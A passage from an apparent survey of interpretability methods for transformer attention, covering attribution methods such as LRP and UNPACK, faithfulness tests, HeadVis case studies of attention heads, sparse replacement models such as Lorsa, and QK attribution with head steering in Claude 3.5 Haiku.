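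Because AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the factors in each multiplication, it can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The inputs get relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 and 4 first. In either case, setting any one input to zero removes the whole 24. For two small attention networks without a softmax, which differed only in the order of multiplication, the scores had a correlation of 0.79.

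A third approach, ALTI-Logit, also holds the attention weights fixed, but it doesn't trace contributions back through the MLPs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared ALTI-Logit with both kinds of LRP on a task where the model chooses between singular and plural verbs.

Backward methods that use gradients also depend on how noisy the gradients are. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that removing and rescaling some backward paths raised the average faithfulness score of its circuits from 74.2 to 94.1 percent on a standard vision transformer, and from 52.2 to 82.3 percent on the image-text model CLIP.

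### UNPACK

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, try to get interactions between components, routes through the model and scores for input tokens from a single calculation. Their method, UNPACK, treats attention heads and MLPs as the same kind of operation, in which a set of selection strengths $\phi_i$ multiplies a set of values $U_i$. In a head, the strengths are the attention weights over source positions. In an MLP, they are the activations of its neurons, and each neuron's value is the fixed vector it writes to the residual stream. UNPACK freezes all these strengths at the values they had in one ordinary run. It then works backwards:

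1. It measures how far each component's output points in the direction $d$ that favours the predicted token. This is the component's credit $I$.
2. It divides the credit among the component's source positions or neurons, according to what each one wrote along that direction:

$$I_i = I\, \frac{\phi_i\,(U_i \cdot d)}{\sum_k \phi_k\,(U_k \cdot d)}$$

3. It passes each share to the earlier components that built it. For a head, a third goes to those that built the query, a third to the key and a third to the value. For an MLP, everything goes to the components that drove the neuron.
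4. It repeats the second and third steps, with the component's own output as the new direction $d$, until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

If positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the fraction in the second step becomes very large. For contributions of 0.5 and −0.4, the shares would be 5 and −4 times the credit. UNPACK therefore keeps the denominator at or above 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, which reduces the shares to about 0.69 and −0.56. Without this floor, the token scores did no better than chance. The floor and the equal thirds are choices Chen and colleagues made, although they argue that the model's structure alone justifies their graph.

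The second step uses the values as well as the weights, so it avoids giving attention sinks too much credit. When Chen and colleagues divided the credit by attention weight alone, the first position ranked as the most important token in 32 percent of one set of short prompts, compared with none when they used the formula above.

They score the interaction between an earlier component and a later head by computing the earlier component's contribution to the head's query-key scores and taking its standard deviation over source positions. Adding the same amount to every score leaves a softmax unchanged, so only differences between positions can alter the attention pattern. For a later MLP, they use the length of the vector that the earlier component adds to the neurons' inputs.

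They tested these scores on five Pythia language models. They subtracted one component's output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later MLPs, and then measured how much worse the model predicted text. The table shows the rank correlation between the interaction score and this drop in performance, computed within each layer and then averaged.

| Model size (parameters) | Ablations | Attention | MLPs |
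|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

These correlations are strong, even in the larger models. They are somewhat inflated, though, because Chen and colleagues chose five components per layer to cover the range of scores, and widely spaced items are easier to rank. The scores predict which ablations do more damage but not how much damage they do, so they don't meet the stricter definition of faithfulness that Madsen and colleagues proposed.

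UNPACK measures what each component contributed in the original run, which can differ from the effect of removing it. Chen and colleagues examined a task in GPT-2 small where the model completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". UNPACK ranked highly the heads that earlier researchers had identified by patching, but it also gave a lot of credit to heads in the first layer. On similar prompts where no name repeats, the heads found by patching lost most of their credit, while the first-layer heads kept theirs. The first-layer heads therefore seem to contribute much the same thing to every prompt. Finding this out required a second, matched set of prompts, which many tasks don't have.

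### Removing the input piece by piece

The usual test of an input map is deletion, which removes the highest-scoring parts of the input first. If the map is good, the model's confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank input and adds the highest-scoring parts first, so confidence should rise quickly. Two related scores use a single cutoff. Comprehensiveness is the change in the prediction when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is how well the prediction holds when only those words are kept. Many papers also run a deletion test that removes the lowest-scoring parts first, and report the gap between the two confidence curves.

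The table compares the two kinds of LRP with one other method on each test. The first four rows come from *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, the fifth from Chen and colleagues, and the last three from Arras and colleagues, who checked how often the verb's subject was among the two top-scoring tokens. Higher scores are better, and gaps can be compared only within a row.

| Model | Test | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Other method |
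|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out | 0.22 | 0.52 | Rollout 0.08 |
| BERT, SST | Deletion gap | 0.83 | 0.79 | Rollout 0.35 |
| BERT, IMDB | Correlation with leave-one-out | 0.25 | 0.26 | Rollout 0.04 |
| BERT, IMDB | Deletion gap | 6.36 | 6.75 | Rollout 1.47 |
| GPT-2 small | Deletion gap | 0.066 | 0.049 | UNPACK 0.085 |
| BERT | Subject in top two | 0.775 | 0.688 | Gradient 0.775 |
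| GPT-2 small | Subject in top two | 0.705 | 0.738 | ALTI-Logit 0.867 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Subject in top two | 0.884 | 0.690 | ALTI-Logit 0.690 |

Rollout is clearly worse than LRP on BERT, but the rest of the ranking depends on how many words are removed. On SST, CP-LRP is much better at predicting the effect of removing one word, while AttnLRP does slightly better when many are removed. Leave-one-out scores give the exact effect of each single removal, yet on IMDB their deletion gap was only 3.14, less than half that of either kind of LRP. The effect of removing many words from a long review is not the sum of the effects of removing each one.

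The verb test checks whether a map matches English grammar, which is a test of plausibility. It is evidence about faithfulness only if the model uses the subject to choose the verb. Arras and colleagues could not explain why ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP did best on Llama, since the models have mostly similar components.

A map can apparently do well on the deletion gap just by finding words that matter in general. On GPT-2 small, a method called Information Flow Routes scored 0.084, almost the same as UNPACK, even though the scores it assigns don't depend on which next token is being explained. Small choices in the set-up also have large effects. When Chen and colleagues applied AttnLRP to GPT-2's raw output scores, which are around −100, it passed in only 6 percent of examples. Subtracting the average score over the vocabulary beforehand raised this to 99 percent.

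Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, extended the idea behind rollout to text that a model writes step by step. The nodes of their graph are words or sentences rather than features. They score how much each generated sentence depends on everything before it, set negative scores to zero, scale the rest to add up to 1 and sum over all paths back to the prompt. On deletion tests with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, this method did better than summing only the prompt's direct effects in all 80 comparisons they tabulate. However, the tests replace prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, and some of the scoring methods do the same, which may help those methods. The graph also can't show that a sentence counted against an answer, because negative scores are dropped.

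### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to these tests is that an input with parts removed is unlike anything in the training data. The model's confidence may fall because it has lost the evidence it was using, or because the input has become strange. Chen and colleagues saw this problem in GPT-2, which became more likely to predict line breaks and punctuation as they blanked out more of a text. They therefore tested only sentences where it had confidently predicted a content word.

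One response is to remove words at random, with probabilities set by the map, instead of removing every word above or below a threshold. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this introduced a new bias. The sufficiency version of the test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so a map with higher scores keeps more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the established method DeepLIFT kept 20. The random scores beat all six established methods in the comparison.

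Their solution is to raise all of a map's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, raising scores of 0.81 and 0.25 to the power of 0.5 gives 0.9 and 0.5, which increases the expected share of words kept from 53 to 70 percent. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words, and Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5 to 95 percent.

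With this control, every method beat random scores on sufficiency, on average, but none clearly led. The results for comprehensiveness were weaker. On each of the two models, from the Llama and Mistral families, at least two established methods did worse on average than random scores. Huang and Chan's method, which combines query-key similarity, values and gradients, came first on both models, though by only 0.520 to 0.517 on one. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about a half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the maps put the top words in the wrong order. They accept that their test still produces unnatural inputs because it blanks out word vectors.

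A more thorough remedy is to train the model on inputs with parts missing, which is what the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues asks for. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, did this for images. Their "attention" is a learned mask and their classifier is a convolutional network, so the results don't carry over directly to transformers. One network produces a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1, and a second classifies both the original image $x$ and a masked version:

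$$x_{\text{masked}} = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot N$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $N$ is random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the image. Training both networks together makes masked images part of the classifier's training distribution.

On 500 ImageNet photographs, the masks scored 57.5 percent on insertion and 16.0 on deletion, where lower is better. Occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the effect, scored 57.2 and 18.7 on the same classifier. Occlusion outperformed the masks for roughly the first 20 percent of pixels, so it was better at finding the few most important regions.

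A mask shows that the visible regions were enough for the classifier's prediction on the masked image, but not that the classifier needed them or that it used nothing else when given the whole image. The network that produces the mask also receives the whole image, so the mask's shape could reveal something about the answer. Masking lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on ImageNet and by 8 on CIFAR-100, which has much smaller images. Because the classifier has to be trained to handle masks, the method explains a newly trained model and can't be applied to an existing one.

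## What does looking at a head's activations over many texts reveal, and what does it miss?

Rollout, LRP and the other corrected maps each explain one prediction on one input. To find out what a head does in general, researchers run the model on a large sample of texts and look for regularities in where the head attends. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis for this purpose and used it on heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They concluded that a head's behaviour across all kinds of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

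### How the pictures are built

The main HeadVis display groups excerpts by their largest attention weight, so a user can start with the texts on which the head is most active. A second view lists the tokens that give or receive the most attention on average. Reading excerpts for every head would take too long, so HeadVis also computes summary scores and uses them to plot all the heads. Lin and Chanin found an induction head in the small model Qwen 3.5 0.8B by sorting its 192 heads on a single score.

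An induction head continues patterns from earlier in the text. If a text mentions the species "Glenea anticepunctata" and later repeats "Glenea", the head attends to the token that followed "Glenea" the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how this works in small models. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The induction head's query can then find a position whose previous token matches the current one.

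Larger models are harder to take apart in this way, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens repeated in the same order. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy (prefix matching), and its output must make that token more likely (copying). *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) scores prefix matching by repeating 50 random tokens four times and averaging the attention that each token gives to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. About 3 percent of the heads in Llama 3 8B scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. The induction score in HeadVis is the same kind of average, but taken over ordinary text.

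A high score does not mean that induction is all a head does. Olsson and colleagues looked at three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model, all of which met their definition:

| What the head does on meaningful text | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats sentences from earlier in the text | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Finds the matching word in a translation of the same sentence | 0.85 | 0.20 |
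| Finds an earlier line of the same type, such as a month followed by a fruit | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The two more abstract heads scored higher on prefix matching than the one that copies literally, so this score alone could not have told them apart. A low score can also mislead, because the HeadVis score counts only exact repeats. It misses heads that do "fuzzy" induction, such as the one that links "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

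Neither score measures whether the model's output depends on the head. Olsson and colleagues tested this in small models by ablating heads. In the small models without MLP layers, almost all of the improvement in prediction from early to late tokens came from induction heads. They did not ablate heads in their largest models, where the evidence is mainly that induction heads and this improvement appear at the same point in training.

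The last HeadVis view uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. HeadVis collects a head's queries, keys and outputs at the token pairs where the head's output is largest, then plots each set along those directions. Separate clusters suggest separate behaviours. Luger and colleagues use the plots only to generate hypotheses, because clusters can differ in ways that don't affect the attention score, and the plot can leave out directions that contain real differences.

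### A head with three behaviours

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They identified a head that attends from each line break to an earlier one, which helps the model estimate the line width.

On a broad sample of text, the same head also did two other things. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, and the head attends from the second to the first, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776. It also joins the parts of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Luger and colleagues could assign most of the examples they saw to one of the three behaviours, which formed distinct clusters in all three PCA plots.

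The top examples suggested that the head links the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999, and the feature attributions supported this. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Someone browsing the top examples would probably miss this limit, because those examples show where the head did attend. Finding where a behaviour stops requires testing inputs on which the head could have attended but didn't.

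### The odd one out

Another head mostly attends between place names, along with some people and sports teams. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team for which Kidd is best known. This oddity led Luger and colleagues to test their own sentences. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. They guessed that the head attends to the item that doesn't belong.

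To test this, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. If the head's attention had not depended on where the cities were, this would have happened in only about 20 percent of sentences.

The head's queries and keys show how it does this. Luger and colleagues took the query for each country and the keys for many cities, subtracted the averages, and measured the cosine similarity between them. A country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (a mean of −0.47) and was unrelated to those of foreign cities (+0.01). In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar (+0.17), so the head's weights reverse the relationship. The foreign city doesn't have to score high to get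 the most attention, because the softmax divides a fixed total and the other cities' scores are low. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

They then returned to the ordinary texts, expecting the pattern to be obvious, but it still wasn't. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others had no odd one out. The most puzzling example was a text about a trip to Zambia, in which the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87.

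In the QK attribution, the top pair joined an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a". The only Zambian word earlier in the text was "chikumbuso", the name of a non-profit organisation. Luger and colleagues searched for a head that attended from "a" to that word, and found one in an earlier layer that writes exactly these Zambian features. So the later head attends to "a" at least partly because of what the earlier head wrote there. The text alone doesn't show this, and an attention map with "a" highlighted would look like noise.

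Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, reduced it to 0.10. Both results fit same-set suppression. But the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so the fact that Ivory Coast is not Zambia explains only part of the attention from "Ivory" to "a". These experiments measured attention, not its effect on the model's next word.

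### More tests with controlled inputs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same two steps to explain why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same job. GPT-2 small has two in one layer, called 5.1 and 5.5. The SAE features associated with 5.1 suggested that it attends only after at least two matching tokens in a row. On repeated random tokens, 5.1's induction score was below 0.3 for a one-token match and rose above 0.7 for longer matches, while 5.5 scored about 0.7 for a one-token match.

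They then took real texts with longer matches and replaced one of the matching tokens with a random one. The score for head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43. Labelling both as "induction heads" would have hidden this difference.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested heads that seem to help a model work out which meaning of an ambiguous word a sentence intends, by changing the word's position and part of speech. Heads in a model with 410 million parameters were much more robust to these changes than heads in a model with 14 million. The small model's heads may do something simpler that happens to help with disambiguation. Yet ablating heads did about 30 times more damage in the small model, perhaps because the work is spread over far fewer heads. So the heads that mattered more to their model fitted the label "disambiguation head" less well. As Kadem and Zheng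 point out, ablating a head with several functions shows that it matters but not which function it was serving.

### Why a head may be the wrong unit

The line-width head may not be unusual. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues examined the ten SAE features most closely tied to it. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90 percent of heads have at least two unrelated roles. They tested one of these, head 10.2, without using the SAE. Ablating it hurt the model's performance more than ablating any other head in its layer, both at copying a digit from earlier in the text and at completing a shortened web link. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) also found heads that serve several relations between words. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention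 Head Channels* (2026) argues against the common practice of giving each head a single name, partly for this reason.

The 90 percent figure may be too high, because features that people see as unrelated can play the same role in a head. Luger and colleagues examined a head that earlier work had linked to answering multiple-choice questions. None of its top examples were multiple-choice questions, and its PCA plots showed one continuous cloud. In the cases they traced, the head matched "this is the relevant content" with "about to produce that content", whether the text was a quiz, a sentiment label or a dialogue. The features involved pointed in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. Their best guess is that the head has one general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced because they have no description precise enough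 to test against every example.

The opposite problem arises when a behaviour is spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into many simple pieces, each of which can extend across all the heads in a layer. The method trains the pieces so that only a few matter on any input, and so that removing any combination of the others, even one chosen to do the most damage, changes the output little.

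One head in this model looks like a standard "previous-token head", but only about 60 percent of its attention goes to the previous token. Removing one piece of the query weights sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that is active on punctuation and line breaks, which makes most of the layer's heads attend to earlier punctuation. So one head in this layer takes part in several behaviours, each of which involves several heads.

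Researchers often call this attention superposition, by analogy with MLP layers, which represent more features than they have neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to keep the term for layers that spread computations across a smaller number of heads. Luger and colleagues want to see a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together, and they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Attention to the previous token probably wouldn't qualify, because it is easy to see in one head.

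A head can also be hard to describe because it compares positions in many ways at once. If its queries and keys have length $d_k$, its weights can be written as a sum of $d_k$ simple terms, so that the score (leaving out the scaling factor) is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{d_k} (x_i \cdot u_r)(v_r \cdot x_j)$$

Each term in a head's attention score compares one direction $u_r$ at the reading position with one direction $v_r$ at the source. The number of terms is the rank of the head's query-key weights, which can be as high as 64 in GPT-2 small. The output weights can have the same rank, so a single head can write unrelated results in different directions and so have several behaviours without superposition. An MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart.

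High rank matters less if only a few terms are large on a given input. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found this pattern in a toy model, but only when the text contained a pair of features that the head responds to. In the Pythia heads it studied, the score generally became more concentrated in a few terms during training. This helps to explain one attention edge at a time, but it doesn't give a short description of the whole head. If the answer-selection head has one behaviour that needs many terms, splitting it up would not make it easier to understand.

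### Replacing the heads

Three methods are meant to do for attention layers what transcoders do for MLP layers. In all three, each learned unit writes along a single direction, and a given text activates only a few units.

Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end. Each feature direction $d_m$ therefore contains a section $d_{m,h}$ for every head $h$, and they estimate that head's share of the feature from the section's length:

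$$\text{share}_{m,h} = \frac{\|d_{m,h}\|}{\sum_{h'} \|d_{m,h'}\|}$$

In GPT-2 small, replacing a layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction did 1 to 24 percent as much damage as setting the output to zero, depending on the layer. Earlier researchers studying the "Alice and Bob" task knew that some heads pass on information about the repeated name's position, but not how the model represents it. The SAE features suggested that the model tracks whether the name first came before or after "and".

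Kissane and colleagues tested this by patching in activations from other prompts. When those prompts had new names and extra filler text but kept the same order around "and", the model kept 93 percent of its preference for the right name. When they only changed "and" to "alongside", it kept 43 percent. This is stronger evidence than a change in attention because it shows an effect on the model's output. But the SAE uses only the heads' outputs, which are computed after the heads attend, so it can't explain why they attended where they did.

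Multi-token transcoders, which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Progress on Attention*, include the movement between positions. An encoder finds features at the source position, and each feature $m$ then moves along its own mixture of the original heads' attention maps:

$$A^{(m)} = \sum_h w_{m,h}\, A^{(h)}$$

A decoder turns the result into an output at the reading position. One learned feature attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. When Jermyn and colleagues allowed each feature to use only one head, the transcoder typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features attended between unrelated tokens more often. This is fairly good evidence that some behaviours are spread over several heads, although it depends on the transcoder's features dividing up the layer in a reasonable way. The method shows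 where each feature's information comes from and goes to, but it takes the attention maps $A^{(h)}$ directly from the model, so it doesn't explain them either.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which learns new attention maps. Lorsa replaces the 32 heads in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B with about 32,000 smaller ones, of which 128 are active on any token. For the prompt "36+62=", three of the new heads together pick out the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43 and the other two to overlapping ranges of last digits, so only 36 fits all three. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads scored about as well as sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on automated ratings of interpretability. About a quarter of the learned units were spread over several of the original heads.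 One of these units, which predicts "you" by induction, was split almost equally between two original heads that both do induction anyway.

Lorsa comes closest to explaining where a layer attends, but it has two weaknesses. First, He et al. found that simpler queries and keys hurt performance, so they kept the original size and made groups of 64 or 128 new heads share the same ones. Each group's attention is therefore about as hard to explain as an ordinary head's. Second, they trained Lorsa only to match the layer's output, so it need not attend to the same places as the original model. A Lorsa map is a hypothesis about the model's attention that still needs testing. Most of the new heads were also inactive, and Lorsa's errors resembled those of SAEs trained on the same layer, which suggests that both methods miss some of the same computation.

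Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain the attention maps directly by rebuilding them from features that each contribute one simple query-key term. They struggled to match the maps using only a few active features, and about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction however many others they added. They suspect that such simple terms aren't enough, though they can't rule out a problem with the training.

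Giving each unit a single output direction also splits up behaviours that may belong together. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of separate induction features for predicting different tokens, such as "board", although a single head can apply the same copying rule to all of them. Luger and colleagues propose starting with the line-width head rather than a whole layer. They would look for weights for three heads that each carry out one of its behaviours, and check that the three together reproduce its output.

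## Why does a head attend where it does, and what does it pass on?

Lorsa and multi-token transcoders replace an attention layer with simpler units, which leaves largely unexplained why the original heads attend where they do. Kamath and colleagues kept the original heads and explained their attention scores with QK attribution. They combined this with a calculation of which heads carry information from one feature to another, and tested the results by steering Claude 3.5 Haiku.

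### Breaking down a score

An SAE rewrites the vectors at a reading position $i$ and a source position $j$ as

$$x_i = b + \sum_m a_m f_m + e_i, \qquad x_j = b + \sum_n c_n f_n + e_j$$

Here $a_m$ and $c_n$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, $b$ is the SAE's constant, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the errors it leaves. The score before the softmax is bilinear, which means that it is linear in either vector if the other stays fixed. Multiplying out (and again leaving out the scaling factor) gives

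$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m c_n \,(f_m^\top W_{QK} f_n) + \text{terms containing } b,\ e_i \text{ or } e_j$$

The expression in brackets is a fixed weight for each pair of features. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, it depends only on the model's weights and the SAE, so one can compute it without running the model on any text. The text determines how strongly each feature is active, and a pair with a large weight adds nothing unless both features are active.

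Among the terms containing $b$, those that combine a reading-side feature with the source's constant add the same amount to the score of every source position, so the softmax cancels them out. Those that combine a source-side feature with the reading side's constant don't cancel, and they make the head attend more to certain tokens whatever the reading position contains. The full sum equals the score exactly, but if the error terms are large, the named pairs explain only part of it.

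Suppose a head responds to only two pairs of features, a "name" pair with a weight of 0.5 and a "family" pair with a weight of 1. In the name pair, the feature at the reading position has a strength of 2 and the feature at source A has a strength of 3. In the family pair, both features have a strength of 1. The score for A is 2 × 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 3 + 1 = 4, and three quarters of it comes from the name pair.

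If the only other source, B, has a score of 5, then B gets $e^5/(e^4 + e^5)$, or about 73 percent of the attention, and A gets 27 percent. Explaining A's score therefore doesn't explain its attention weight. If B's features have strengths of 1 and 4, the comparison looks like this:

| Pair | Score for A | Score for B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Family | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | −1 |

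The head attends more to B than to A because of the family pair, but someone who looked only at A would conclude that it attends to names. Kamath and colleagues can compute these contributions, including negative ones, for every source position, but they still have to search them by hand for the competitors that matter.

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents ACC++, a method that tries to explain the attention weight itself and accounts for competition in the softmax. Its conference version, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, adds that the method needs only one run of the model, without a replacement model or patching. Across many versions of the "Alice and Bob" task in three language models, ACC++ found no single circuit for the task, because the components involved changed with the structure of the prompt.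 An explanation of a head's attention in one sentence may therefore not hold for a differently worded sentence that poses the same problem.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Earlier attribution graphs, such as those in *Circuit Tracing*, did not explain attention. They treated the attention weights from one run of the model as constants. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains, once transcoders have replaced the MLP layers, freezing the attention weights and the normalisation of the residual stream removes every remaining nonlinear step between two features. The direct effect of one feature on another is then exact, but it leaves out any effect that a feature has by changing where a head attends. The contributions in the earlier three-token example had the same limitation.

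For many prompts, the main thing to explain is why the model attends to a particular position. For the "Aunt Sally" text from the first section, the original graph has a strong edge from the "Sally" features to the output "Sally". The edge correctly shows that the model copied the name from earlier in the text, but not why it attended to that token rather than another. The edge is also a sum over all the heads that could have carried the information, so the graph doesn't show which of them did. Kamath and colleagues say that these gaps made the graphs useless for many prompts.

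The problem is still common. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for the image generator FLUX.1, also treats attention weights as constants and describes breaking them down into features as "a separate, harder problem".

### Finding the heads behind an edge

To decide which scores are worth explaining, Kamath and colleagues calculate a head loading, which is one head's share of an edge in the graph. For a source feature $f_s$ with strength $a_s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $f_t$ with strength $a_t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

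$$L_h = a_s\, a_t\, (f_t^\top W_{OV}^{h} f_s)\, A^{h}_{ij}$$

The term in brackets measures how strongly the head turns the source feature into the target feature, and the attention weight scales the result. A head that attends strongly can therefore have a small loading. If both features have a strength of 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.9 and a bracketed term of 0.1 has a loading of 0.09, while a head with an attention weight of 0.3 and a bracketed term of 2 has a loading of 0.6. An attention map would highlight the first head more, even though it contributes less.

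This formula works only if the two features are one layer apart. Across more layers, information can pass through one head in the first layer, skip the second, pass through another head in the third, and so on. In a model with 32 heads per layer, there are 33 options at each layer (any one of the heads, or none), so there are about 1.5 quadrillion routes across ten layers, not counting the choice of positions.

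Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then runs only from one layer to the next, so it can involve several heads in parallel but never a chain of heads. They also tried multi-token transcoders and SAEs on attention layer outputs, but with both, errors built up across layers until they dominated the graph. The disadvantage of using residual-stream SAEs is that the MLP layers are nonlinear, unlike with transcoders, so an edge through an MLP may hold only for the prompt being studied.

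A team at Fudan University added attention to the graphs in another way. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes their graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B, which include Lorsa's small heads as nodes alongside the transcoder features. These graphs can show what each small head does on a prompt, but like Lorsa itself, they are a weak guide to the original heads.

### Steering what a head looks for

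In the "Aunt Sally" text, the copying takes two steps. First, a group of heads carries information from "Aunt" to "Sally". Their attention scores come mainly from "first name" features at "Sally" and from features at "Aunt" that respond to titles before a name, including "Mr.". At the second "Aunt", other heads then attend to names in general and, more specifically, to the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing the aunt-or-uncle features from those heads' keys stopped the copying, as the first section described. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position out of this analysis, although they expect it to matter when a text mentions several people with titles.

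In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", where the model predicts "Sue" after the second "Mary", two pairs of features contributed to the attention score. A "Mary" feature matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and the features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak. The head therefore added at least two independent comparisons, and a display of only the top pair would have left one out.

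Kamath and colleagues had to steer many heads at once, probably because later heads compensate. Compensation is a problem for any attribution based on a single run, because the heads that would take over if others were removed may have small loadings in that run. The attribution can therefore describe the run correctly and still overestimate the effect of removing the heads it lists.

The next experiment used the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est*, which the model completes with "grand". Earlier graphs had edges from "small" features to "large" features, and Kamath and colleagues had guessed that special heads reverse a word's meaning. The head loadings pointed to a limited set of heads. These heads' scores depended on "opposite" features at the reading position and adjective features at the source. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in the heads' queries,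 the model began to predict "petit" itself and words with similar meanings, such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the adjective features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also reports features for "large" and "opposite" behind one attention edge, in a model trained to attend sparsely.

For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the old graph showed only that the letter B led to the answer "B". QK attribution showed that the heads involved tend to attend to "correct answer" features in any context, and more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues tested this by moving the "correct answer" feature from the tokens of option B to those of option A or C, which changed the model's answer. They could therefore explain how the model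 selects the answer it has marked as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. The graph suggested that features for 1945 and for the end of the war were involved, but error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

In the most informative experiment, Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". The graph traced both answers back to fairly similar features at "banana", which left the difference unexplained. The head loadings showed that different heads carried the edge in each case, which the researchers call concordance heads for "yellow" and discordance heads for "red". Banana and yellow features together raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while banana and red features did the opposite.

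They then ran the "yellow" prompt but added a "red" feature and subtracted a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The evidence is strong because the steering changed only the inputs to these heads, so the rest of the model still received the original text. Scaling the output of just one of these heads could also change the answer. Going from "No" to "Yes" required stronger steering, which may mean that several heads must each find a match before the model answers "Yes".

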